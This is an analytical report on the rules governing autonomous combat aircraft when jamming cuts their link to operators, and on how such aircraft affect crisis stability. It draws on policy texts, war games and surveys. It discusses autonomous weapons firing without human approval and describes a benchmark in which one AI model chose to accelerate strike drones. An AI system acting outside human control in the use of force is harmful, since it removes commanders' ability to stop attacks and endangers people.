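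Next, someone fires a missile at the CCA. These rules don't restrict turning away, because that uses no force. The aircraft can also jam the missile's radar, because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't require supervision. Shooting the missile down is harder to classify, because the exemption for defending uncrewed aircraft covers only operator-supervised weapons, and jamming has cut the aircraft off from its operator.

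On a strict reading of the directive, the CCA does not qualify as an operator-supervised weapon. The definition requires a design that lets operators intervene even when the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. An aircraft that operators can stop only over a jammable link does not meet that requirement. On a looser reading, operators need only be able to intervene when the link works. The directive does not settle which reading is right.

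The exemption might also allow the CCA to fire back at the jet that launched the missile. It covers "defending" uncrewed aircraft, but for crewed aircraft it covers only "local defense" that intercepts urgent or overwhelming attacks. A CCA therefore has more room to attack the launching jet to protect itself than to protect a crewed aircraft. The target must be "materiel", meaning equipment, a term the directive defines by reference to another Pentagon document. A fighter probably counts even with a person inside, since air-defence weapons that rely on similar exemptions also fire at crewed aircraft.

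Finally, the missile may be heading for the crewed fighter instead. Shooting it down fits the exemption for defending people, and the word "networked", added in 2023, allows the defending weapon to be on a different aircraft. Attacking an enemy fighter that is 60 kilometres away and has not fired would be hard to count as intercepting an attack. The supervision problem remains, but it may be smaller here because the CCA is probably close to the fighter it protects, which makes their link harder to jam.

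### What the Air Force has promised

The Air Force's public promise is stricter than the directive. If the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", a jammed CCA cannot attack a new fighter, shoot down a missile or fire back at whoever launched it, whatever exemptions apply. It may still be able to attack a target approved earlier, depending on whether that approval counts as the decision or the operator must confirm just before launch.

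Neither this promise nor White's remark about pilot-defined parameters specifies what the aircraft does when it loses its link. The clearest public description appears to be Kendall's 2024 statement that a CCA would return home by default if it lost communications. That would be stricter than the 2012 rule, which let a jammed aircraft finish an approved attack. But Kendall left office in January 2025, before either type of CCA had flown, and commanders may be able to change the default. The Air Force could publish the default without revealing radio frequencies or tactics, though an enemy would then know for certain that jamming sends the aircraft home.

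### What the Pentagon can change by itself

The executive branch can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new edition appears to have been made public by early December. It could restore the lost-communications rule or loosen the exemptions further.

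According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum asks that the revised directive ensure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable for the memorandum's requirements. A commander can be accountable for a jammed aircraft but unable to stop it.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the new edition sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for the CCA, because public accounts of its flights do not yet describe combat under heavy jamming.

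The Pentagon also wants to adopt uncrewed weapons faster and plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command partly ready by October 2027. The command's approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about building uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. It does not mention human control, but it is only one sentence long, so the command may still write strict rules for lost links.

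Suppliers can set their own limits, but the Pentagon has resisted them. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

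A defence secretary cannot change the law of war, which requires commanders to direct attacks only at military targets and take feasible precautions to spare civilians, whether or not a data link works. It does not specifically require a person to approve each shot. A lawyer assessing a jammed CCA would therefore ask whether it can tell a bomber from an airliner in the area where it is flying, and what its commander knew about that ability when sending it there.

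### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress can write parts of the directive into law, and the Pentagon could not then change those parts by itself. The Arms Control Association reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology, so the committee wanted to set conditions for these weapons without stopping them.

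Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data, keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository.

Jamming would affect these safeguards differently. A fail-safe that switches to manual control does nothing while the data link is jammed, because the operator needs the link to control an uncrewed jet. To keep control of the weapons, designers would have to add an automatic rule, such as holding fire when the aircraft has had no recent contact with its operator. The aircraft can store records on board without a link, but investigators can read them only if they recover the aircraft. An enemy that recovers it first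 might learn how it chooses targets.

The repository could be the most useful of these measures for improving lost-link behaviour. The inappropriate turn that Search had to correct on a CCA's first autonomous flight would presumably count as unintended behaviour. If testers in different services reported such events in the same way, engineers could look for patterns that no single programme has enough flights to reveal. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

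The draft would make the existing senior review a legal requirement. It would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, a phrase promoted by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. The phrase alone may not achieve that, because a commander who switched on an autonomous mode two hours before an attack could be responsible for it without having chosen the target.

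The House version of the bill called for guidelines on AI that recommends or influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines could cover software that labels an unknown aircraft as hostile before a pilot approves the shot. They would help with automation bias while the link works, but not with what the aircraft does after the link fails.

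The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The section headings in its procurement and research titles do not mention human judgment over autonomous weapons, fail-safes or an incident repository, but the Senate committee's safeguards could be elsewhere in the bill. Any that survived would become law only after both chambers passed the bill and the president signed it.

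### Is the American standard too vague?

Critics argue that "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean almost anything, and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to guarantee that members of the armed forces hold final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the moves in Congress but argue that important gaps remain in civilian protection.

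Defenders reply that no single level of human control suits every weapon. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government argued that the right level can vary between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A ship facing 20 missiles may need to fire without waiting for approval, but an aircraft looking for targets over a city should wait. The ban on firing without permission that followed the Patriot shootdowns supports this argument, because it also weakened the defence against ballistic missiles.

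The argument is much weaker as a reason to have no fixed rule for lost links. The 2012 edition combined the flexible standard with a firm ban on semi-autonomous weapons choosing new targets when communications failed, and the Pentagon kept both for a decade. The Senate committee's draft also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, while leaving room for judgment elsewhere. Congress could similarly require a jammed CCA to hold fire on new targets without deciding how a ship should defend itself against missiles.

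Such a rule would have the same military drawback as any hold-fire setting, since jamming would still stop the aircraft from firing. But it would make commanders seek an exception openly, before a war, instead of relying on different readings of "operator-supervised".

### Britain, Turkey, China and Russia

British policy uses similar language. Its military rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider policy document describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The wording emphasises control more than the American phrase does, but "context-appropriate" leaves just as much to interpretation. One official could argue that less human involvement is appropriate under jamming, and another that an aircraft most needs a firm limit then.

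Turkey, which builds the Kizilelma, belongs to NATO, whose principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These principles are political commitments, and Turkey could meet them with either a strict or a permissive lost-link setting.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics, including that no person takes part at any stage of the task and that no one can stop the weapon once it has started. A jet that would obey a recall order as soon as the jamming ended could fall outside that definition, even if it attacked several aircraft while jammed.

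Russia has argued in the same talks that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. That position would allow Russia to program an aircraft to return home or choose new targets when jammed, as long as its use complied with the law of war.

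## Theories of how autonomous fighters affect crisis stability

American, Chinese and Russian policies all leave room for more than one lost-link setting, and a rival cannot tell which one an aircraft is using by looking at it. In a crisis, each side has to guess how the other's jets will behave. The economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such guessing can lead to violence that neither side wants. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and may suspect that the other has the same fear, so one of them shoots first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

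### A model of striking first

Suppose two air forces face each other in a crisis. For each side, peace costs nothing, striking first costs c, and suffering the first strike costs a larger amount, d. A side that puts the chance of an enemy attack at p expects waiting to cost p × d. It does better to strike when that is more than c:

p > c ÷ d

| Case | c | d | A side strikes if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
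| Starting case | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Faster attacks do more damage | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |
| Dispersed, replaceable aircraft limit the damage | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Cheap uncrewed jets make attacking less costly | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |

If each side puts the chance that the other will attack at 0.30, both wait in the starting case. If faster weapons then lower the threshold for striking to 0.25, both strike, even though neither wants a war or has become more suspicious. One side's fear can also give the other a reason to strike first. A commander who thinks the rival is peaceful may still realise that the rival is frightened enough to strike, and should then expect an attack.

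The numbers are invented, so only the direction of each change is meaningful. The model also gives each side just two choices, whereas a real government could also withdraw its aircraft, issue a warning or call the other side. It assumes that both sides know the costs and that peace has a cost of zero, which is untrue for a country that expects to fall behind. Its most important limitation is that it treats war as a decision, so a threshold of 0.80 offers no protection against a fight that software starts by mistake.

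### Speed and unforeseen reactions

Much of the pessimistic case concerns fighting that starts by mistake. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two rivals' swarms of autonomous weapons close together in a severe crisis. Whichever side reacts late may lose its swarm, so the software has a fraction of a second to evade or counter-attack. A sudden turn, a simple malfunction or sun glint that looks like a rocket flame could set off the shooting.

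Altmann and Sauer add that nobody can test these encounters beforehand. An air force can train its software against copies of itself and imagined enemies, but not against a rival's secret programs. Making the software predictable would help, but Leys points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one. That is a good reason to let software vary its manoeuvres, but a weaker reason to let it decide when to fire, because an aircraft with a fixed rule against firing without approval can still fly unpredictably.

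Rare errors become likely over many encounters. If four uncrewed jets from each side meet 100 times, and each jet has a 1 in 1,000 chance per meeting of mistaking a harmless move for an attack, the chance of at least one mistake is about 55%. Human pilots make mistakes too, but four pilots may disagree about what they see, while four copies of the same program could all be misled by the same low sun. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions like this.

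A commander's intent is also hard to program. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that commanders can give people an order like "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." A pilot can work out roughly what that means when a rival shows off by flying too close. Scharre doubts that AI would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that it might.

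Horowitz (2026) answers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that many such warnings, at least about nuclear weapons, assume that states will act foolishly. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over whether a conflict grows. The U.S. Air Force's promise to leave every weapon release to a person fits this view. If both sides kept such a promise, their uncrewed jets could manoeuvre dangerously around each other but could not start firing missiles by themselves.

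The disagreement is about whether states would keep such promises under competitive pressure. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except in areas where events move faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to do so, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. The pressure to follow would be strong in dogfights but much weaker in long-range combat, where a person has time to approve a shot.

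### Losing an aircraft but not a pilot

Leys, then a law student at Yale, sets one scenario in the South China Sea. An F-35 with four uncrewed wingmen flies through airspace that China claims the right to control, and a Chinese drone harasses them. One wingman's software detects a threat to the F-35. The Chinese drone is too close to shoot safely, so the wingman rams it.

When both governments lose only uncrewed aircraft, neither has a death to avenge, so both can let the matter drop more easily. But because patrols risk less, each side sends more of them. Leys concludes that uncrewed aircraft may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". The total risk of war depends on both changes, so it stays the same if confrontations become four times as common and each is a quarter as likely to lead to war.

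A missing pilot can also widen a conflict even if no one seeks revenge. A rescue may send helicopters and escorts into hostile airspace, where the enemy can shoot at them, and a captured pilot gives the enemy a hostage. An uncrewed jet avoids both problems. It can also hold fire when a human pilot might shoot to survive, because machines have no instinct for self-preservation. Altmann and Sauer attribute this last argument to supporters of autonomous weapons.

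This restraint makes most sense for an uncrewed jet flying alone. In Leys's scenario, the danger to the F-35's pilot prompted the ramming. If designers program wingmen to protect people, an enemy that flies close to a formation of crewed and uncrewed jets may still provoke an attack.

Large numbers of CCAs could strengthen deterrence. If the U.S. Air Force spreads about 1,000 of them over many small bases, an enemy could not destroy most of them in one surprise attack. But the same fleet could launch a surprise attack. Altmann and Sauer argue that low casualties, low cost and swarms that are hard to stop would together give an advantage to whoever attacks first.

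The model shows why the overall effect is uncertain. Suppose dispersal halves the damage from a first strike, while better attacking weapons raise it by 60%. Then d is 80 and the threshold is 0.50, slightly safer than the starting case. If uncrewed aircraft also halve the cost of attacking, the threshold drops to 0.25. Nobody has measured these effects for real fleets, but war games, surveys and past drone incidents give some indication of how people respond to losing a machine.

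Deterrence also depends on what the enemy thinks a government will do after an attack. Schelling observed that a small American garrison on an ally's soil can deter an invasion it could not stop, because its soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Leys warns that robots cannot serve this purpose. An uncrewed squadron on an ally's territory might therefore fight better than a crewed one but be less convincing evidence that the government would join the war, unless the enemy also had to attack the ground crews.

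### Accident or attack?

After an uncrewed jet fires, its own government may not know why. Leys argues that if no one can be blamed for an attack, there is no one to retaliate against. In Leys's example, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying politicians. Russia blames a software fault, and nobody can check. The United States, which does not want to fight Russia, could accept the explanation and press for inspections instead of military action.

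In another of Leys's scenarios, the same uncertainty contributes to a war. An American uncrewed jet attacks a Chinese radar that it has classified as hostile. Both are destroyed along with their records, and each government accuses the other of provoking the fight.

The possibility that an attack was a malfunction helps governments de-escalate if they already want to. A government can also falsely blame a malfunction for a deliberate attack, but doing so would make its next real accident much harder to explain.

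### Stock market flash crashes

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which weapons escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Altmann and Sauer point out that computer programs already set off similar runaway reactions in civilian life. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs, both working as designed, drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's, so each round raised both prices by more than a quarter. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed trading played an essential part, American share prices collapsed until automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading.

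The comparison explains well how such a loop could form. Two air forces would write their programs separately, and each program would respond sensibly to the other's last move, but no one would have examined how the two programs interact.

The comparison with trading programs is weaker on speed. Trading programs can react to each other in milliseconds, but a missile may take 20 seconds to arrive, and a fighter carries only a few. Two formations could use up their missiles within minutes, and people would then have to decide whether to send more aircraft, unless commanders had given software authority over the whole force. A flash skirmish is therefore easier to imagine than a flash war, but it could still kill pilots and leave leaders with conflicting accounts and very little time to decide what to do next.

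Markets are safer in other ways. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but no authority can stop two opposing air forces. Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions happen in markets every day, so regulators get constant practice. Rival uncrewed fighters may meet so rarely that their first serious runaway reaction happens in a crisis.

An air force could limit the damage from a bad reaction by, for example, making each aircraft stop after one shot until a person renews its permission to fire. During jamming, however, the renewal could not get through, and the aircraft could not keep fighting.

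### The jamming dilemma

A lost-link rule that disarms the aircraft gives an enemy a reason to jam first. Suppose dispersed CCAs have raised a country's threshold to 0.80, but they all fly home when they lose contact. An enemy who jams them can attack the crewed fighters while the CCAs are away. If this raises the damage from a first strike from 50 back to 100, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and the country loses the stability it gained from dispersal.

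Jamming is also a tempting first move because it kills nobody and the jammer can stop at any time. If jamming has a downside of 10 and would prevent damage of 100, it is worthwhile under the formula once the chance of attack exceeds 0.10. A cautious commander might therefore start jamming long before wanting a war. The other side would see its uncrewed jets turn away and have to decide whether the jamming was a precaution or the start of an attack. If its estimate of the chance of attack rose from 0.10 to 0.50, past its threshold of 0.40, it would strike.

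The advantage from jamming may not last long. In the earlier worked example, an aircraft could restore its link by flying back towards its controller for about four minutes. The jammer would have to use those minutes to gain much, so the other side might expect an attack to follow. Jamming also reveals roughly where the jammer is and may disrupt friendly links. Two air forces that rely on uncrewed jets therefore both have some reason to avoid jamming, while a country with mostly crewed fighters has less to lose from it.

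If autonomous aircraft can keep fighting while jammed, an enemy gains little by jamming them. Scharre writes in Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that an enemy can counter drones that need no communications link only by finding and destroying them. But autonomy also takes away the enemy's least violent way of stopping the aircraft, so a country that wanted to keep uncrewed jets away from its coast would have to shoot at them.

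Nuclear strategists have had a similar argument. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that a country might automate nuclear retaliation so that an enemy gains nothing by destroying its command links. The study also describes the danger that automated systems will act on false alarms, which early-warning systems produced several times during the Cold War.

For a fighter, an ordinary loss of contact would be the false alarm. Suppose an air force flies 20 uncrewed patrols a day through a 30-day crisis, and faults or friendly jamming cut the link on 1% of them for long enough to trigger the lost-link rule. Over the crisis, six aircraft would be free to choose their own targets even though the enemy had done nothing.

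A threat that jammed aircraft will keep fighting can deter jamming only if the enemy knows about it and believes it. Secretly programming the aircraft to fight on creates the same danger without deterring jamming. But if the programming is announced, a rival that expects jammed jets to attack may shoot them down before it tries anything else.

Commanders also need to be able to stop an attack. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if the enemy believes that complying will prevent the threatened harm. In Leys's scenario, American robot submarines lose contact during a war with China, and one sinks a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire because nobody can tell it that the fighting has paused. China then breaks off the talks. An uncrewed fighter would run out of fuel within hours, so it could not keep breaking a ceasefire for weeks, but it could still break one in its first hours,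 when neither side has much reason to trust the other.

### Between going home and fighting on

Several intermediate settings ease one part of the dilemma without making the other as bad as it could be. For example, an aircraft could withdraw only until it regains contact, then wait there for orders. It would stay armed and fairly close, so the enemy would gain less by jamming it. The Ukrainian unit's tactic of trapping drones by switching its jammer on and off could defeat a simple version of this rule. That would matter less in a crisis than in a war, because it would mainly push the two sides further apart.

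Whether a rule that permits only self-defence prevents escalation depends on what counts as defence. If jammed jets may turn away and release decoys but not shoot, a false alarm on both sides will scatter two formations and probably hurt nobody. If they may fire back, one jet could misread another's hard turn and launch a missile. The other side's software would then be responding to a real attack, and the two air forces could end up fighting even though both had followed the rule.

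Another rule would let a jammed aircraft finish attacks that a person had already approved. Before anyone has fired, the aircraft would normally have no approved targets, so it would hold fire. Once a war had started, the rule would keep jamming from cancelling every attack under way. The main danger would come at a ceasefire, when an aircraft might act on an approval given minutes earlier. Giving approvals the short expiry time suggested above would remove most of that danger. Combined with withdrawal when no approved target remains, this rule looks like the best compromise for crisis stability, although it would still give an enemy some reason to jam before the first shot.

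An air force could instead program its jets to withdraw if jammed in peacetime and give them more freedom once war begins. Shortly before a war, an enemy who expects this change will want to jam the aircraft before it happens. A government that had kept its jets set to withdraw would also struggle to prove it without an agreed way to check.

### When air combat touches nuclear forces

Air forces often try to open a path through enemy defences by attacking radars and command posts, some of which may also serve nuclear forces. Horowitz notes that a country with combined nuclear and conventional command systems could find its nuclear forces threatened in a purely conventional war. An air base may also house both ordinary fighters and aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. The attacker may only want to protect its bombers from missiles, but the defender sees its means of detecting or answering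 a nuclear attack being destroyed.

The loss of a radar could also make a false alarm more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the new system and thought five missiles made no sense as a first strike. According to Scharre, Petrov also checked with the ground radars, which had detected nothing, and he reported a malfunction. If uncrewed jets had just destroyed those radars, an officer in Petrov's position would have no second source to check and a much better reason to believe the warning.

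Lost-link behaviour adds to this risk. A jammed aircraft with permission to attack any radar in an area might hit a radar that warns of nuclear missiles, and its controller could not stop it. An air force can exclude known nuclear sites from the targets a jammed aircraft may attack without waiting for a treaty. The exclusion works only if planners know which sites have a nuclear role and the aircraft can determine its own position.

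Altmann and Sauer also fear that swarms of small drones could attack antennas, sensors and nuclear delivery systems. They concede that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming a nuclear rival this way, but argue that the mere possibility would increase distrust. Drones that track mobile missile launchers could have a similar effect. Horowitz replies that finding a launcher is only part of the task. A missile flying at 300 metres a second from 300 kilometres away takes nearly 17 minutes to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 11 kilometres in that time. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time.

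Speed could raise the nuclear danger even if nobody attacks a nuclear site. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. Leaders who fear sudden defeat might authorise field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch missiles as soon as they receive warning of an attack. But Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already allow for setbacks in a conventional war, so a quick defeat in the air would not necessarily make deterrence fail.

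He expects the danger to depend mainly on how confident a country is that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back. A country with that confidence has a low d in the model, and less reason to take risks with AI or to act on an uncertain warning. The same air campaign could therefore be much more dangerous against a country with a few exposed launchers than against one with submarines hidden at sea.

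### Incentives to race

Crisis stability and arms races affect each other. A country that thinks its rival is pulling ahead expects to lose influence or security even if nobody attacks. If that expected loss is 20, with c at 40 and d at 100, the country's threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.25 because waiting has become less attractive.

Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race because software is easy to copy and civilian industry already makes many of the parts. They report that the number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. But a simple armed drone is much easier to build than an uncrewed fighter. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) puts the CCA among the systems least likely to spread, because of its cost and the sophisticated organisation needed to operate it, so a race in uncrewed fighters would probably involve only a few rich countries at first.

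*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI language models, presents the choice of whether to limit autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would both be safer if they limited the drones, but each fears that the other will secretly accelerate and gain an advantage. In the printed example, one model chose to accelerate and another chose to limit. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the incentive but does not show how governments behave.

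The prisoner's dilemma fits competition over the number of aircraft better than competition over lost-link rules, which govern what a jet does when jamming cuts off its human controllers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race ahead even if it knew that the other would not. An air force may well want more fighters than its rival, however many the rival buys. It has less reason to let jammed jets choose their own targets, since they could shoot down its own pilots. If it would forbid jammed jets from choosing targets as long as its rival did too, each side needs only assurance that the other will hold back, which is an easier problem to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

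In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" but warns that countries that believe they are in one may cut corners on testing. Horowitz's 2026 article suggests this would do the most harm early on, because people often overestimate new technologies at first and trust them too little later. He developed the idea for AI in nuclear systems, but it applies just as well to fighters. CCAs are now entering service with little public evidence of how they fight under jamming, so commanders may be most likely to overrate them in the first few years.

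## War games, surveys and real drone incidents

Researchers have tested some of these theories, especially the idea that a government will tolerate the loss of an uncrewed aircraft because nobody died. Most of the tests use imaginary crises. Real incidents help check the results, although no two incidents differ only in whether a person was aboard.

### The same crisis with and without a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave seven teams the same crisis, varying only the kind of aircraft the enemy shot down. The 28 players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team acted as planning staff for an American commander.

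In the story, a missile from the fictional country of Katunia destroys an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed propeller aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

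| What the team recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A mission to recover remains or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Weakening the enemy's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Punishing the enemy | 0 | 2 |
| Fear that retaliation would widen the conflict | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The result in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether they lost a drone or a crewed aircraft, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. But four teams are too few to show that teams would rarely recommend strikes over the loss of a drone. Even if half of all such teams would recommend them, all four would decline about one time in 16.

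Players who lost the drone joked about it. One suggested sending Katunia a bill, and another said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost the crewed MC-12 said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that had lost a crew tried to limit the damage. One spent much of its time arguing over whether to hit a whole company of missile sites, one site or none. It decided to hit one, using an aircraft that would attack from allied airspace.

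The teams that lost a drone planned responses. One planned a show of force, and another wanted to send a second reconnaissance flight. A third proposed sanctions, threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again, and wanted fighters to escort future drones. Crewed escorts would put pilots within reach of the same missiles, so the next incident might kill someone.

The Predator also cost only about $4 million, and one player called it "a mostly disposable asset". An officer on one of the drone teams said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify a strike or a special forces raid. A CCA could be that sensitive, because its wreckage might reveal its sensors or lost-link rules. However, the United States did not attack Iran to recover the stealthy RQ-170 in 2011, which suggests that leaders can tolerate even a sensitive loss.

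The players faced no opposing team, so nobody learned how Katunia would have responded to their plans. They were also American military personnel, and elected leaders may worry more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks in a game than in a real crisis. That possibility makes the drone teams' restraint more convincing and the other teams' readiness to strike less convincing.

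### A survey that separates the crew from the deaths

In the game, losing a crewed aircraft always meant four deaths, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers and varied both the type of aircraft and the pilot's fate. Some officers read about a drone, and others about a pilot who was dead, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

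On average, the officers chose milder responses to an attack on the drone than to one on a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference. An attack may seem worse if it could have killed someone.

The survey cannot show how far a crisis might spread, because the strongest option it offered was one limited airstrike. It also tested responses to a deliberate attack and did not vary whether a person or software had fired the missile, so it does not measure how officers would respond to an autonomous weapon's mistake.

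### RAND's game of autonomous forces

RAND, an American research organisation, examined autonomous weapons more directly in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its war game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance its power. All sides had AI and autonomous systems, as the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

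China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people aboard much of its equipment. The Americans and Japanese mostly kept decisions with people and sent uncrewed machines forward. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account of what followed.

The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This did little harm, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the system. China then only watched while the Americans and Japanese held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to work fully autonomously.

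China's AI next directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines, AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. "It was a different game after that," Wong says. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew beyond the missiles' range. China declared victory and the game ended, but the American side said it would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

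RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the war game. The moves point at least as strongly to two other causes. China's AI made a move the Americans could not interpret, and China may have thought it could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. The allies did not strike back after the first such loss, but the losses accumulated. People rather than software then made the decision that caused the first deaths.

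The players also used autonomy settings as signals. To show resolve, they set a ship's defences to fire without approval. In a real crisis, a rival could not see the setting and might not believe an announcement of it.

RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Leys's warning about uncrewed garrisons. But it also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally, so the change might do less political harm than Leys feared.

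RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and much more likely when machines decide and people are exposed to attack. A CCA that waits for human approval fits the first arrangement. If it can choose its own targets when jammed, it comes closer to the second, because its software could then decide to attack aircraft with pilots aboard. But the safer arrangement put the Americans and Japanese at a military disadvantage in the war game, because it left them reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict escalated.

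RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. One game cannot separate the effect of AI from the players' personalities. A more cautious team playing China might have called off the blockade after its first failure, even with the same machines.

### War games with CCAs

The main recent war game to include CCAs examined how to win a war rather than how to avoid one. *Rebuilding America's Air Force* (Gunzinger and Penney, 2026) describes the game's scenario, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035. Two teams of American and allied planners received different mixes of aircraft and played against a team of China experts. About 60 people took part, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*.

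Both teams had too few crewed aircraft to attack continuously, so they had to send them in waves. They used CCAs and other uncrewed aircraft to pressure Chinese forces between waves. The planners treated CCAs as an addition to advanced crewed jets, not a replacement.

Gunzinger and Penney recommend basing uncrewed aircraft as close as possible to the fighting, in the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Bases there are within easy reach of Chinese missiles. The game's assessors found that both teams would have lost more aircraft to missile attacks than in air combat.

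CCAs would therefore improve crisis stability only if they were hard to attack on the ground. Gunzinger and Penney want CCAs that need few supplies and change bases from time to time.

The planners could attack early-warning radars, headquarters and missile sites in mainland China. The target list contained only conventional military targets, so the game left out the danger of hitting a radar that also serves nuclear forces. The published findings compare how well the forces fought but do not measure whether CCAs made escalation more or less likely.

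The Mitchell Institute, which ran the game, belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and it recommended more money and more aircraft based on the results. Its military findings may still be right, but a group with other priorities might have studied how to end the war sooner.

An earlier Mitchell Institute exercise, in 2024, used CCAs to harass Chinese forces and make it harder for them to choose targets, according to The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025). These tactics would be useful once a war had begun, but in a crisis they could persuade a defender that an attack was already under way.

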